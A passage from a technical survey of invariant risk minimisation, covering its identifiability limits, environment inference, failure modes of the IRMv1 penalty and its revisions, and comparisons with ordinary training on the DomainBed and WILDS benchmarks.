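No method of this kind can detect a shortcut that is equally strong in all the training environments. If a photo agency prints its logo on 90% of cow pictures in every country, the logo passes any test of invariance. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a linear model in which the target produces the spurious features. If the target does so with the same strength in every environment, no amount of data can identify the stable features.

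When the strengths do differ, their general condition for success requires one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem. Under further assumptions, the number of examples needed per environment is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so doubling the difference cuts that number to a quarter. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

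Their own results on Colored MNIST support this only in part. When colour was equally reliable in all the training environments, IRM's worst-group accuracy was 61% and ERM's was 54%. When its reliability differed strongly, the figures were 84% and 76%. IRM should have had no advantage in the first case, because the penalty had nothing to detect, yet its lead was almost as large as in the second. Most of the lead in the second case therefore probably came from some other effect of the penalty or the tuning.

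Zhou and colleagues also show that informative environments may not be enough. They construct problems, with as few as two environments, where an exhaustive search finds the stable feature from a moderate amount of data but no fast algorithm can, if a related problem of finding a sparse signal is as hard as they assume.

Partial variation can mislead as well. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives small examples with two input features in which two feature sets are invariant across two environments, but only one remains invariant when a third environment is added. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that two assumptions are necessary for invariance to single out the direct causes of Y. Without the first, a set that omits some of the causes can be invariant, and without the second, so can a set that includes effects of Y.

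The requirements are lower when researchers know more about the structure of the data. According to *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025), two environments besides a base one are enough to identify the causal graph of a nonlinear system if only the noise distributions change between environments. For general mixtures of hidden sources, the number of environments needed usually grows in proportion to the number of sources. The paper's result applies to data on the causal variables themselves, rather than to pixels or words.

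### Changing class proportions

IRM can also reject a good feature because class proportions differ between environments. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, the best classifier on the stable features contains the constant log(η/(1 − η)), where η is the share of positive labels. This constant is 0 if half the animals are cows and 2.2 if 90% are.

Suppose that, in every country, a picture of a cow is four times as likely as a picture of a camel to contain a certain blurry shape. Where the two animals are equally common, a picture with this shape shows a cow 80% of the time. Where 90% of the animals are cows, it shows a cow 97% of the time. The link from animal to shape is the same in both places, but the average label given the shape is different. IRM requires this average to be constant, so the shape fails the test even though it is a stable feature.

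Differences in label proportions between environments cause problems mainly in anti-causal tasks, where the label produces the input. If the input instead determines the label by a fixed rule, an environment with more cow-like inputs has more cow labels, but the average label for a given input stays the same. A feature that identifies the label with certainty is safe in either case, because it still does so when the proportions change.

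Grunenwald and colleagues avoided the difficulty in their anti-causal text task by keeping the class proportions equal across environments. A developer with labelled data can usually do the same by resampling. But the resulting model is fitted to those proportions, so its probabilities will be off on data where the proportions differ.

### Inferring the environments

Most datasets come without environment labels. *ZIN* (Lin et al., 2022) proves that an algorithm cannot, in general, find the environments in such data without further assumptions or information.

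The two countries from the first section show why. Shape was right 85% of the time in both, while colour was right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In a second world with the roles reversed, colour would be right 85% of the time in both countries, and shape 80% in one and 90% in the other. If the two features err independently within each country, pooling equal amounts of data from both countries gives exactly the same distribution in either world. An algorithm given only the pooled data must therefore give the same answer in both worlds, and that answer is wrong in one of them.

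Methods that infer environments must therefore assume something about which features are spurious. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager et al., 2020) proposed EIIL, which starts from a reference model, such as one trained by ERM. As *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes it, EIIL gives each training example a probability of belonging to one of two environments, and adjusts these probabilities until the reference model violates invariance as strongly as possible. An invariant learner such as IRM then trains on the inferred environments.

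Inferring environments on Colored MNIST with a reference model that relies on colour separates the images whose colour matches the label from those whose colour doesn't. Colour then predicts the label correctly 100% of the time in one environment and never in the other, while shape does so 75% of the time in both. The accuracy of colour therefore differs even more between these environments than between the original ones. In *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023), IRMv1 reached a test accuracy of 68.0% with inferred environments and 67.5% with the original ones, a difference well within the variation between runs.

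The method works here because the reference model relies on the shortcut. Creager and colleagues varied the label noise to test this. Above 20% noise, EIIL did better than IRM with the true environments. Below 10%, shape predicted the label better than colour, so ERM learned shape and EIIL failed. EIIL splits the data to make the reference model look unstable, so when that model relies on the stable feature, the split makes that feature look unstable. The reference model doesn't have to rely entirely on the shortcut, since EIIL also helped on Waterbirds and improved worst-group accuracy on CivilComments without group labels. Creager and colleagues leave open how to choose a reference model in general.

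Pezeshki and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering environments with XRM*, try to make the reference model rely on shortcuts more consistently. XRM trains two classifiers, each on a random half of the data. If one classifier confidently labels a cow on sand as a camel, and the picture is in the other classifier's half, XRM pushes the other to imitate the mistake. Both come to rely more on the background, and XRM bases the environment labels on their mistakes on pictures they haven't trained on. It also uses the number of imitated mistakes to choose its settings. The procedure takes about as long as one ordinary training run.

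Pezeshki and colleagues report that methods for improving out-of-distribution accuracy do as well with XRM's environments as with human-annotated ones. But XRM assumes that mistakes on unseen examples come from shortcuts. Wrong labels and difficult pictures also cause such mistakes, so I expect XRM to be less reliable on noisy data.

ZIN instead uses additional information about each example, such as a photograph's date or location. A function of this information assigns each example to several environments by fractional weights. ZIN searches for the division that gives classifiers fitted separately to each environment the largest advantage over a shared classifier, and for a representation that makes this advantage as small as possible. For this to work, the information must reveal how each shortcut varies, and dividing the data by it must not change the relation between the stable features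 and the label. Location may well meet both conditions for cows and pastures, but the label itself wouldn't, because every picture within an environment would then have the same label.

Later methods often build environments by simpler means. *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025) groups examples with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) also checks whether the input features carry information about the constructed environment. The threshold is 0.05 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and the environments in its tests scored between 0.396 and 0.626. In that paper's setting, the penalty can have an effect only if the environments pass this check, but passing doesn't establish that the shortcuts vary between them. Environments made by dividing photographs by brightness would pass easily, but cows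 might still stand on grass equally often in bright and dark pictures.

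## Where the IRMv1 penalty fails and how it has been revised

IRMv1 only checks whether rescaling the predictions would lower the loss, a weaker test than IRM's full constraint. Kamath and colleagues found a version of the two-bit problem in which this check selects a predictor that relies on colour more than the one ordinary training produces, even with unlimited data.

### Passing the check without being invariant

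In this version shape is the more reliable feature. It disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. Colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The loss is again half the squared error.

| Method | Predictor | Loss at 20% | Loss at 25% | Loss at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 × shape + 0.25 × colour | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
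| IRM, any classifier | 0.80 × shape | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, linear classifier | 0.63 × shape + 0.33 × colour | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 matches ERM when the penalty weight λ is zero and moves smoothly towards the last row of the table as λ grows, so a heavier penalty makes the model use colour more.

All three predictors follow shape when shape and colour disagree, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment, but their confidence is less reliable. In the test environment, an image whose shape and colour agree is equally likely to have either label, yet the last predictor outputs 0.96. When they disagree, shape is right 99% of the time, but the predictor outputs only 0.29.

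The last predictor passes the check because its errors cancel. The table compares its output with the average label in each training environment, for images whose shape is +1.

| Colour | Output | Average label at 20% | Average label at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| −1 | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

The first output is too high and the second too low. Scaling both up would improve one and worsen the other. These two effects balance exactly in each environment, so the slope is zero. An unrestricted classifier could correct the two outputs separately, but the best corrections would differ between the environments, so the full constraint rules this predictor out.

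Kamath and colleagues prove that every invariant predictor passes the scalar check, but some predictors that pass it are not invariant. Widening the last layer doesn't help, because a linear classifier with many inputs is no stricter a check than a single scalar. Adding environments of this kind doesn't help either, because the slope is a straight-line function of colour's error rate, and if it is zero at two rates it is zero at all of them. The linear version gives the same predictor as long as colour's error rate is below about 28% in every training environment.

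The failure was milder in neural networks. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks per method on Colored MNIST with these error rates, and IRMv1's test loss was about the same as ERM's rather than higher. The problem was clearer in networks that processed digit and colour separately, especially when colour was the stable feature.

Even the full version of IRM can select an invariant predictor that does poorly in a new environment. Kamath and colleagues construct an example with two features that each have a stable relation to the label, although no invariant predictor can use both. Each feature is uninformative when its value is 0. If the second feature is rarely 0 in training, the predictor that uses it has the lower loss, so IRM selects it. In a later environment where that feature is almost always 0, this predictor is hardly better than always predicting 0, while one using the first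 feature would work as well as before.

### Sampling error

With limited data, even a stable feature's relation to the label differs slightly between environments. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments. Shape predicts the wrong label 25% of the time in all three, while colour does so 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. IRM correctly selects shape. They then shift all the rates by at most half a percentage point, so that shape is wrong 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% of the time. Deviations of this size occur by chance with about 7,500 examples per environment. After the shift, the linear version of IRM returns the predictor that always outputs 0.

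A small violation adds little to the IRMv1 objective when λ is small, but more as λ grows. On the shifted data, the squared slopes of the predictor 0.5 × shape sum to about 0.00005. With λ = 100,000, this adds 5.1 to the objective, while the predictor's loss is only 0.37 lower than that of always answering 0. Kamath and colleagues suggest increasing λ only as the dataset grows. They also suggest relaxing the full constraint to accept a classifier whose loss is within a small margin of the best, but leave open how to do this in practice.

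### Networks that fit every training example

A large network can also reduce the penalty to zero by memorising the training labels. With squared loss, each example contributes (f − Y)·f to the slope, and this term is zero when the output f equals the label Y. A network that reproduces every training label therefore has zero loss and zero penalty in every training environment, regardless of which features it uses on new data, and raising the penalty weight λ does not change this.

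With cross-entropy, the penalty approaches zero without reaching it. If every correct label has a logit of 10, the slope is about 0.00045, and the penalty is only 0.02 even when multiplied by λ = 100,000. At a logit of 15, with the same λ, it is about 0.000002.

On Colored MNIST, a network could therefore avoid the penalty by using colour for most images and memorising the exceptions. The small network, short training and noisy labels in the original test made this difficult, but a large network trained to zero error could do it.

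### Starting points and schedules

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) identifies four distinct predictors with zero penalty in a regression with one stable and one spurious feature. They are the best invariant predictor, the predictor that always outputs 0, and two predictors that use the spurious feature. One of those last two has a lower training loss than the invariant predictor. With a penalty weight of 50,000, the result of gradient descent depended heavily on the initial weights, and most runs missed the invariant solution.

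In their image experiments, IRMv1 often shrank all outputs to almost zero, even when the penalty started late in training. On Colored MNIST, its loss was 0.69 in both training and testing, the same as the loss from giving every image a probability of 50%. But its accuracy was 73% in training and 23% in testing, so the signs of the tiny outputs probably still followed the colour.

Part of the problem was the optimisation method. Huh and Baidya also tried an augmented Lagrangian, which keeps the penalty weight moderate and gives each constraint a multiplier that accumulates the remaining violation. This raised IRMv1's test accuracy on Colored MNIST to 66%.

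On a version with 10% label noise, it reached 91% accuracy, close to the 94% of a network trained without the colour correlation, but its test loss was 0.47, about twice that network's 0.24. As in the two-bit case, measuring only accuracy would have missed most of the remaining reliance on colour.

*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) identifies batch size as another neglected setting. Training with small batches improved IRM methods more than several techniques designed to make large-batch training work. The paper also recommends testing on a range of environments, because a badly chosen test environment can make a model look invariant when it isn't.

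### Changing what the penalty compares

Most revisions of IRMv1 compare some other quantity between environments. Two small problems are enough to distinguish these revisions, the two-bit case where IRMv1 fails and Example 1, in which X₁ is the stable variable and X₂ the spurious one. The table gives the best predictor that satisfies each method's condition, assuming unlimited data and exact enforcement.

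| Method | Condition | Two-bit case | Example 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | Rescaling the predictions helps in no environment | 0.63 × shape + 0.33 × colour | X₁ |
| V-REx | The risk is equal in all environments | 0.80 × shape | X₂ |
| Fishr | The gradients have equal variance in all environments | 0.80 × shape | Always 0 |
| MRI | The average of output × label is equal in all environments | 0.80 × shape | Always 0 |

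V-REx, which Krueger and colleagues introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2021), penalises differences in risk. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, write it as

minimise Σ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · Var(Rᵉ(Φ)) over Φ

where the variance is taken over the training environments. The reasoning is that if a change in the environment has already altered the risk in training, a larger change may raise it much further.

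In the two-bit case, the absolute gap between the two training losses is 0.1 × colour weight × (1 − 0.8 × shape weight). The gap is zero when the colour weight is zero or the shape weight is 1.25, but the loss is higher in the second case. V-REx therefore selects shape once λ is large enough.

V-REx fails on Example 1. The correct predictor, Ŷ = X₁, has an expected squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so V-REx penalises it. Ŷ = X₂ has an error of 1 in both, so V-REx selects the spurious variable. The method needs the target to be about equally noisy in every environment, an assumption that Arjovsky and colleagues had deliberately dropped.

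Fishr compares gradients. For each environment, it computes how much the gradient of the loss with respect to each classifier weight varies from one example to the next. Let vᵉⱼ be this variance for weight j in environment e, and let d be the number of weights. The penalty is

λ · (1/d) Σⱼ Varₑ(vᵉⱼ)

where Varₑ is the variance over environments. With a scalar classifier, the predictor that misleads IRMv1 has an average gradient of zero in both two-bit environments, but the gradient's variance is 0.091 in one and 0.109 in the other. Fishr therefore penalises it. In Example 1, the variances for Ŷ = X₁ are 100 and 400, so Fishr penalises the correct predictor too.

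In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) tested both methods on handwritten digits with a bright marker in the corner as the shortcut. The marker's correlation with the label varied slightly across four training environments and reversed in the test. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A quarter of the labels were noisy, so a model that used only the digit could reach about 0.75.

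When every environment contained the same digit images and differed only in the marker, V-REx and Fishr both reached 0.735, against 0.215 for ERM. When the environments contained different but closely matched images, both methods reached only about 0.55 at penalty strengths that preserved most of their digit recognition. Each environment in this second setting also had only a quarter as many training images, which probably contributed to the drop. Real environments differ in far more than one marker, so the second result is the better guide to how these methods perform in practice.

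### Reversing the condition

IRM requires the average label for a given output to be the same in every environment. Huh and Baidya reverse this and require the average output for a given label to be the same. They call the method MRI, for "Mirror Reflected IRM". Its trainable version, MRI-v1, imposes a simpler condition:

E[f(Xᵉ)·Yᵉ] = E[f(Xᵉ′)·Yᵉ′] for every pair of training environments e and e′

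This condition is linear in the weights of a linear model, so it doesn't create the separate solutions that trap IRMv1. In the two-bit case, the two averages are 0.8 × shape weight + 0.6 × colour weight and 0.8 × shape weight + 0.5 × colour weight. They are equal only if the colour weight is zero.

Huh and Baidya proved that MRI-v1 removes every spurious feature from a linear model if there are more environments than spurious dimensions and the environments differ enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues obtained the same threshold for IRM, but under narrower assumptions about the data.

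On images that combined a coarse wave pattern, the stable feature, with a fine one, MRI-v1 with the augmented Lagrangian reached 86% test accuracy, the same as a network trained without the spurious correlation. IRMv1 reached 77%. On Colored MNIST the two methods had similar accuracy, but on the version with 10% label noise, MRI-v1 had a lower test loss than IRMv1 (0.29 compared with 0.47).

However, MRI-v1 needs a stronger assumption about the data: the labels and the stable features must each have the same distribution in every environment. In Example 1, the average of X₁·Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so MRI-v1 rules out X₁. The only combinations of X₁ and X₂ that satisfy its condition are uncorrelated with Y, so its best predictor always outputs 0.

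### The total-variation form

Lai and Wang keep IRMv1's slopes and change how the penalty combines them. They relate IRMv1 to total variation, a measure of how much a function changes over its domain, which engineers use to remove noise from images while keeping sharp edges. In image processing, penalising the squared gradient tends to blur edges, and penalising its absolute size preserves them. The revised objective therefore replaces the average squared gradient with the square of the average absolute gradient:

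minimise E[R(w∘Φ)] + λ · (E|∇_w R(w∘Φ)|)² over Φ

The averages are over the classifiers associated with different environments. If two environments have slopes of 0.02 and 0, the average of the squared slopes is 0.0002, while the square of the average slope is 0.0001. If both slopes are 0.01, both quantities are 0.0001. The new penalty uses the square of the average, so it is less sensitive to one environment with an unusually large slope.

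Lai and Wang argue that this allows a wider class of loss functions and makes the risk less sensitive to changes in the environment, and they report competitive results on several benchmarks. But if the classifier stays fixed at 1.0, as in IRMv1, the new penalty is zero for exactly the same predictors as the old one, so it does not fix the failure in the two-bit case.

### One classifier per environment

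Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, avoid the restriction to linear classifiers by giving each environment e its own classifier wᵉ. Predictions use the average of the m classifiers:

w_av = (1/m) Σ wᵉ

Training adjusts each wᵉ in turn to lower the risk Rᵉ(w_av∘Φ) in its own environment. At a Nash equilibrium, changing any one wᵉ alone would not lower the risk in its environment.

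At equilibrium, the average classifier is optimal in every environment. Suppose there are two environments and another classifier w′ does better than the average in the first. Setting the first environment's classifier to 2w′ minus the second environment's classifier would make the average equal to w′, so the original state was not an equilibrium. The argument works for any class of classifiers closed under addition and scaling. With unrestricted classifiers and a search over representations, the method therefore has the same solutions as full IRM, which are 0.80 × shape in the two-bit case and X₁ in Example 1.

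Reaching an equilibrium is harder. The simplest version of the game uses the raw image as its representation, which Ahuja and colleagues justify with a theorem about invertible representations. But an invertible representation can't discard colour. On Colored MNIST, the best classifier for the full image differs between the two training environments, so unrestricted classifiers on the raw image have no equilibrium.

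In practice the accuracy oscillated as the two classifiers pushed the weight on colour in opposite directions. On a similar dataset of coloured clothing pictures, it moved between about 75% and 88%. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training in the low-accuracy phase, when the predictions depended least on colour, and chose the stopping threshold by looking at the accuracy curve. The result therefore still depends on when training stops.

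| Dataset | IRMv1 | Game, raw image | Game, learned representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 62.8 ± 9.6% | 59.9 ± 2.7% | 49.1 ± 3.4% |
| Coloured clothing | 55.3 ± 12.4% | 69.3 ± 5.8% | 70.2 ± 1.5% |

The figures are test accuracies with standard deviations over ten runs. The game's accuracy varied less between runs than IRMv1's on both datasets, but was higher only on the clothing pictures. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* notes that the game produces an ensemble, although a developer may want a single invariant predictor, and proposes a variant that makes the separate classifiers agree. Researchers have also adapted the game for language models.

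None of these revised conditions can distinguish a network that has memorised the training labels from an invariant one. If a network reproduces every training label, its risk is zero in every environment, the gradients vanish and no environment's classifier can improve. With labels of +1 and −1, the average of output × label is also 1 in every environment. Smaller networks, stronger regularisation or earlier stopping can help limit memorisation.

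### How strong the penalty has to be

Wang and colleagues ask how strong the penalty must be before a trained model stops relying on a shortcut. They borrow Lev Landau's theory of phase transitions, such as a magnet losing its magnetism at a critical temperature. The model's weight on the shortcut corresponds to magnetisation, and the penalty strength to temperature.

Their simplest model gives a feature the weight β = w·θ, a product of two trainable parameters, as in a small two-layer network. The strength of the feature's link to the target is a, and γ measures how much the feature's behaviour varies between environments. The ordinary penalty on large parameters has strength μ, and m measures how sharply the loss curves as β changes. One invariance penalty, with strength λ₂, acts on w². Another, with strength λ₄, acts on β². After training, the size of the weight is

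|β| = max(0, |a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ)

Raising λ₂ lowers the numerator until it reaches zero at λ₂ = (a²/μ − μ)/γ. Raising λ₄ only increases the denominator, so the weight shrinks but never reaches zero. In one of the paper's experiments, a = 0.5, m = 2.25, γ = 1 and μ = 0.2, so the threshold for λ₂ is 1.05.

| Penalty strength | Weight with the penalty on w² | Weight with the penalty on β² |
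|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.109 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.003 |

Methods that match the average features across environments behave like the first penalty. Fishr behaves like the second, and so does V-REx if a model that always outputs 0 has the same risk in every environment.

IRMv1 behaves less regularly. In this model its penalty for one environment is proportional to β²(qβ − c)², where c is the average of feature × target and q is the average squared feature. The penalty is zero at β = 0 and at β = c/q, the best weight for that environment, but positive in between. A shortcut weight that starts near c/q therefore has to pass through values with a higher penalty to reach zero. Wang and colleagues predicted that the weight may fall unevenly as λ increases, with sharp drops when λ is large, and observed such irregular paths in their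 experiments.

The theory describes the end of training and predicts how quickly training settles near that end state, but not the step at which a network switches from the shortcut to the stable feature. With a penalty that has a threshold, the settling time is inversely proportional to the distance from the threshold, so a run of fixed length with a penalty just above the threshold could end before the shortcut has disappeared. In the two-parameter model, the predicted and measured numbers of steps differed by less than 0.6%.

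A stable feature also has a threshold, and a good penalty strength lies between the two. With unlimited data, a perfectly stable feature has γ = 0 and the penalty never removes it. In finite samples, chance differences between environments make γ positive. Wang and colleagues measured this effect for mean matching with a penalty strength of 100. The penalty on the stable feature fell from about 2.9 with 256 examples per environment, far above the ordinary weight penalty of 0.2, to 0.05 with 8,192 examples. So the networks lost the stable feature at lower penalty strengths when they had less data.

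Finding the range between the thresholds requires knowing how much each feature varies across the environments that matter. Wang and colleagues note that data from a limited number of training environments don't determine this without further assumptions about the causes.

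## Comparisons with ordinary training on realistic benchmarks

Colored MNIST contains a single, deliberate shortcut. To test whether IRM also helps on less artificial data, researchers compared it with ERM on two large collections of datasets from 2020, DomainBed and WILDS. IRM did no better than ERM overall on either. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but people still disagree about why.

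### DomainBed

By 2020 there were dozens of methods for domain generalisation, the task of training on several environments and predicting well in a new one, but researchers had tested them with different datasets, networks and amounts of tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both co-written the IRM paper, compared nine algorithms under equal conditions.

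The DomainBed test suite has seven image datasets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST (digits turned by different angles) are artificial. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet show the same kinds of object in different styles, such as photographs and drawings. VLCS combines four photo collections, and Terra Incognita contains camera-trap pictures.

For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all environments but one and measured accuracy on the hidden one, repeating this until each environment had been hidden once. They tested each algorithm with 20 randomly drawn settings per hidden environment. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven datasets.

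| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment, left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Examples from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, ERM led by an average of 1.8 points. Most of IRM's deficit in the first row comes from DomainNet, where IRM scored 35.7% and ERM scored 41.2%.

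None of the other eight algorithms beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. With a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) looks back on a later version of DomainBed with fourteen algorithms, and attributes most of the gains reported before that version to inconsistent evaluation.

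### Choosing a model without test data

Researchers usually choose the penalty weight, learning rate and other settings by trying several combinations and keeping the model with the best accuracy on held-out data. In domain generalisation it isn't obvious where those data should come from, and on Colored MNIST this choice determines whether IRM works at all. The next table gives accuracy in the environment where colour indicates the wrong label 90% of the time.

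| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Each training environment, left out in turn | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Examples from the test environment | 30.0% | 65.2% |

On held-out images from the training environments, a network that uses colour scores about 85%, while one that uses only shape can't exceed 75%. Selecting the network with the highest accuracy on these images therefore picks one that relies on colour, even if one of the 20 settings produced a nearly invariant network. The penalty gives up some of the accuracy used for selection in exchange for stability across environments.

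Leaving out each training environment in turn tests the model on an environment it hasn't trained on, but it works poorly here. There are only two training environments, so IRM trains on one and has nothing to compare it with. Colour also predicts the label well in the environment left out.

Choosing an algorithm's settings by test-environment accuracy works, but it requires labelled data that a developer wouldn't have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested each algorithm on these data only 20 times, once for each setting, and don't regard the results as valid benchmark scores. They argue that a domain generalisation algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Any such rule relies on an assumption about how the test environment relates to the training environments, as does the algorithm itself.

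The measure used to select a model also matters. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz cites a 2026 result that selection by likelihood can favour the less accurate model on out-of-distribution data. His figures for the cross-entropy loss show how. The loss is 0.67 for a correct answer given with 51% confidence, 0.71 for a wrong answer when the model gives the correct one a probability of 49%, and 4.6 when it gives the correct one 1%. Suppose one model gets nine of ten examples right hesitantly and one wrong confidently, for an average loss of 1.06. Another model that gets all ten wrong hesitantly has an average loss of 0.71, so selection by loss would choose it over the model with 90% accuracy.

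### WILDS

The environments in DomainBed are often far apart in ways that few real applications require. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge, anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect some labelled cartoons. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as those between hospitals, cameras, countries and users. They kept only shifts that clearly hurt ordinary models, which ruled out several others, including shifts between product categories in Amazon reviews and between users in Yelp reviews. In the tumour dataset, which they kept, ERM's accuracy was 93.2% at the training hospitals and 70.3% at a new one.

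The datasets use different measures, so the scores are comparable only within a row. Higher is better throughout.

| Dataset | Task and measure | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Species at new cameras, F1 score | 31.0 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumours at a new hospital, accuracy | 70.3 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | Genetic changes in cells, accuracy | 29.9 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
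| OGB-MolPCBA | Properties of molecules, average precision | 27.2 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | Wheat heads in new fields, accuracy | 51.2 | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments, worst-group accuracy | 56.0 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | Land use from satellites, worst-region accuracy | 32.3 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | Wealth from satellites, correlation | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | Star ratings, accuracy at the 10th percentile of users | 53.8 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
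| Py150 | Code completion, accuracy on class and method names | 67.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

IRM scored below ERM on eight of the nine datasets where Koh and colleagues tested it. The exception was CivilComments, where they attribute IRM's gain to their implementation, which sampled minority groups more often, a change unrelated to invariance.

Poor model selection is less likely to explain IRM's weak results on WILDS than on DomainBed. Koh and colleagues chose settings using separate validation environments, such as cameras that were in neither the training set nor the test set. This worked at least as well as using data from the training environments, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the opposite. This may be because most WILDS datasets have many more environments, which resemble each other more closely.

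### What the rival methods need to know

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), shown in the last column of the table, applies the robust optimisation described earlier to groups of examples, such as the combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds. It minimises the highest loss of any group. Suppose a background rule is always right on the 95% of pictures where bird and background match and always wrong on the rest, while a shape rule errs on 10% of every group. ERM selects the background rule because its average error is only 5%. Group DRO selects the shape rule because its worst-group error is 10%, compared with 100% for the background rule.

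To define such groups, someone must identify the shortcut and label every training example by it. Where these labels exist, group DRO works well. It raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 56.0% to 70.0%, and it reached 91.4% on Waterbirds in the earlier comparison with last-layer retraining. But when Koh and colleagues used environments such as hospitals or cameras as the groups, group DRO performed worse than ERM.

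Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, doesn't need group labels for the training data. It trains a first model briefly with ERM, then trains a second model with extra weight on the training examples the first one got wrong. In the earlier example of 190 typical pictures and 10 exceptions, if the first model learns the background rule, it gets the 10 exceptions wrong, and counting each of them 19 times gives them the same total weight as the typical pictures. The method still needs group labels in the validation data, to choose how long to train the first model and how much weight to add. It also gives extra weight to mislabelled examples, since the first model gets many of them wrong. Bayat and colleagues' remedy, described earlier, also relies on a model's errors.

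IRM needs only environment labels, which are often available without extra annotation. Group DRO has an advantage on data with known groups because it uses the group labels, so performing worse than group DRO there is not a serious failure for IRM. Performing worse than ERM is more serious, because ERM uses no labels beyond the targets.

### Do the tests contain a shortcut that fails?

A low average score has many possible causes, so Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, propose splitting the error into components. One possible cause is the benchmarks themselves. A pencil sketch has pencil lines whether it shows a dog or a house, so the lines don't help a network tell the two apart. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) distinguishes standard domain generalisation datasets, where the features peculiar to an environment don't predict the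 class, from datasets with a spurious correlation. *Spawrious* notes that FMoW in WILDS tests models on later satellite images but doesn't reverse a correlation from the training data.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, measured two kinds of shift separately. Diversity shift comes from features that occur only in training or only in the test, such as pencil lines. Correlation shift comes from features z that occur in both but have a different relation to the label y:

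½ Σ √(p(z)·q(z)) · |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, summing over z and y

Here p is the training distribution and q is the test distribution. On Colored MNIST, half the images are red and half are green, and colour matches the label in 85% of training images and 10% of test images. The correlation shift due to colour is therefore 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1.

PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 had mainly diversity shift. Colored MNIST, NICO (photographs of animals and vehicles) and a modified version of CelebA had mainly correlation shift.

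| Data | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four datasets with diversity shift | 70.5% | 70.3% |
| Colored MNIST | 29.9% | 60.2% |
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| NICO | 72.1% | 73.3% |

Missing shortcuts don't fully explain the results, because IRM clearly won on only one of the three datasets with correlation shift, Colored MNIST. Its lead on NICO is smaller than the margin of error. None of the other methods beat ERM by much on CelebA or NICO either.

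Tests on medical data gave similar results. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that domain generalisation methods beat ERM significantly only when an artificial spurious correlation was extreme. Even then, they did much worse than an ERM model trained on data without the artificial correlation.

On many domain generalisation benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". If a shortcut fails out of distribution, relying on it more should raise accuracy on the training distribution and lower it out of distribution, which would break the pattern. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, a shift reveals reliance on spurious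 features, and find that most leading benchmarks don't appear to meet those conditions. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation.

Average accuracy can also hide the failure of a shortcut. Suppose a new model gains 10 points on 70% of the test examples and loses 10 points on the other 30%. Its overall accuracy still rises by 4 points. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution tend to have lower OOD accuracy. Some of the subsets they found contained more than half of the test examples. A search can turn up such subsets partly by chance, so this is weaker evidence than a failure on groups chosen in advance. However, the examples in each subset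 shared recognisable features.

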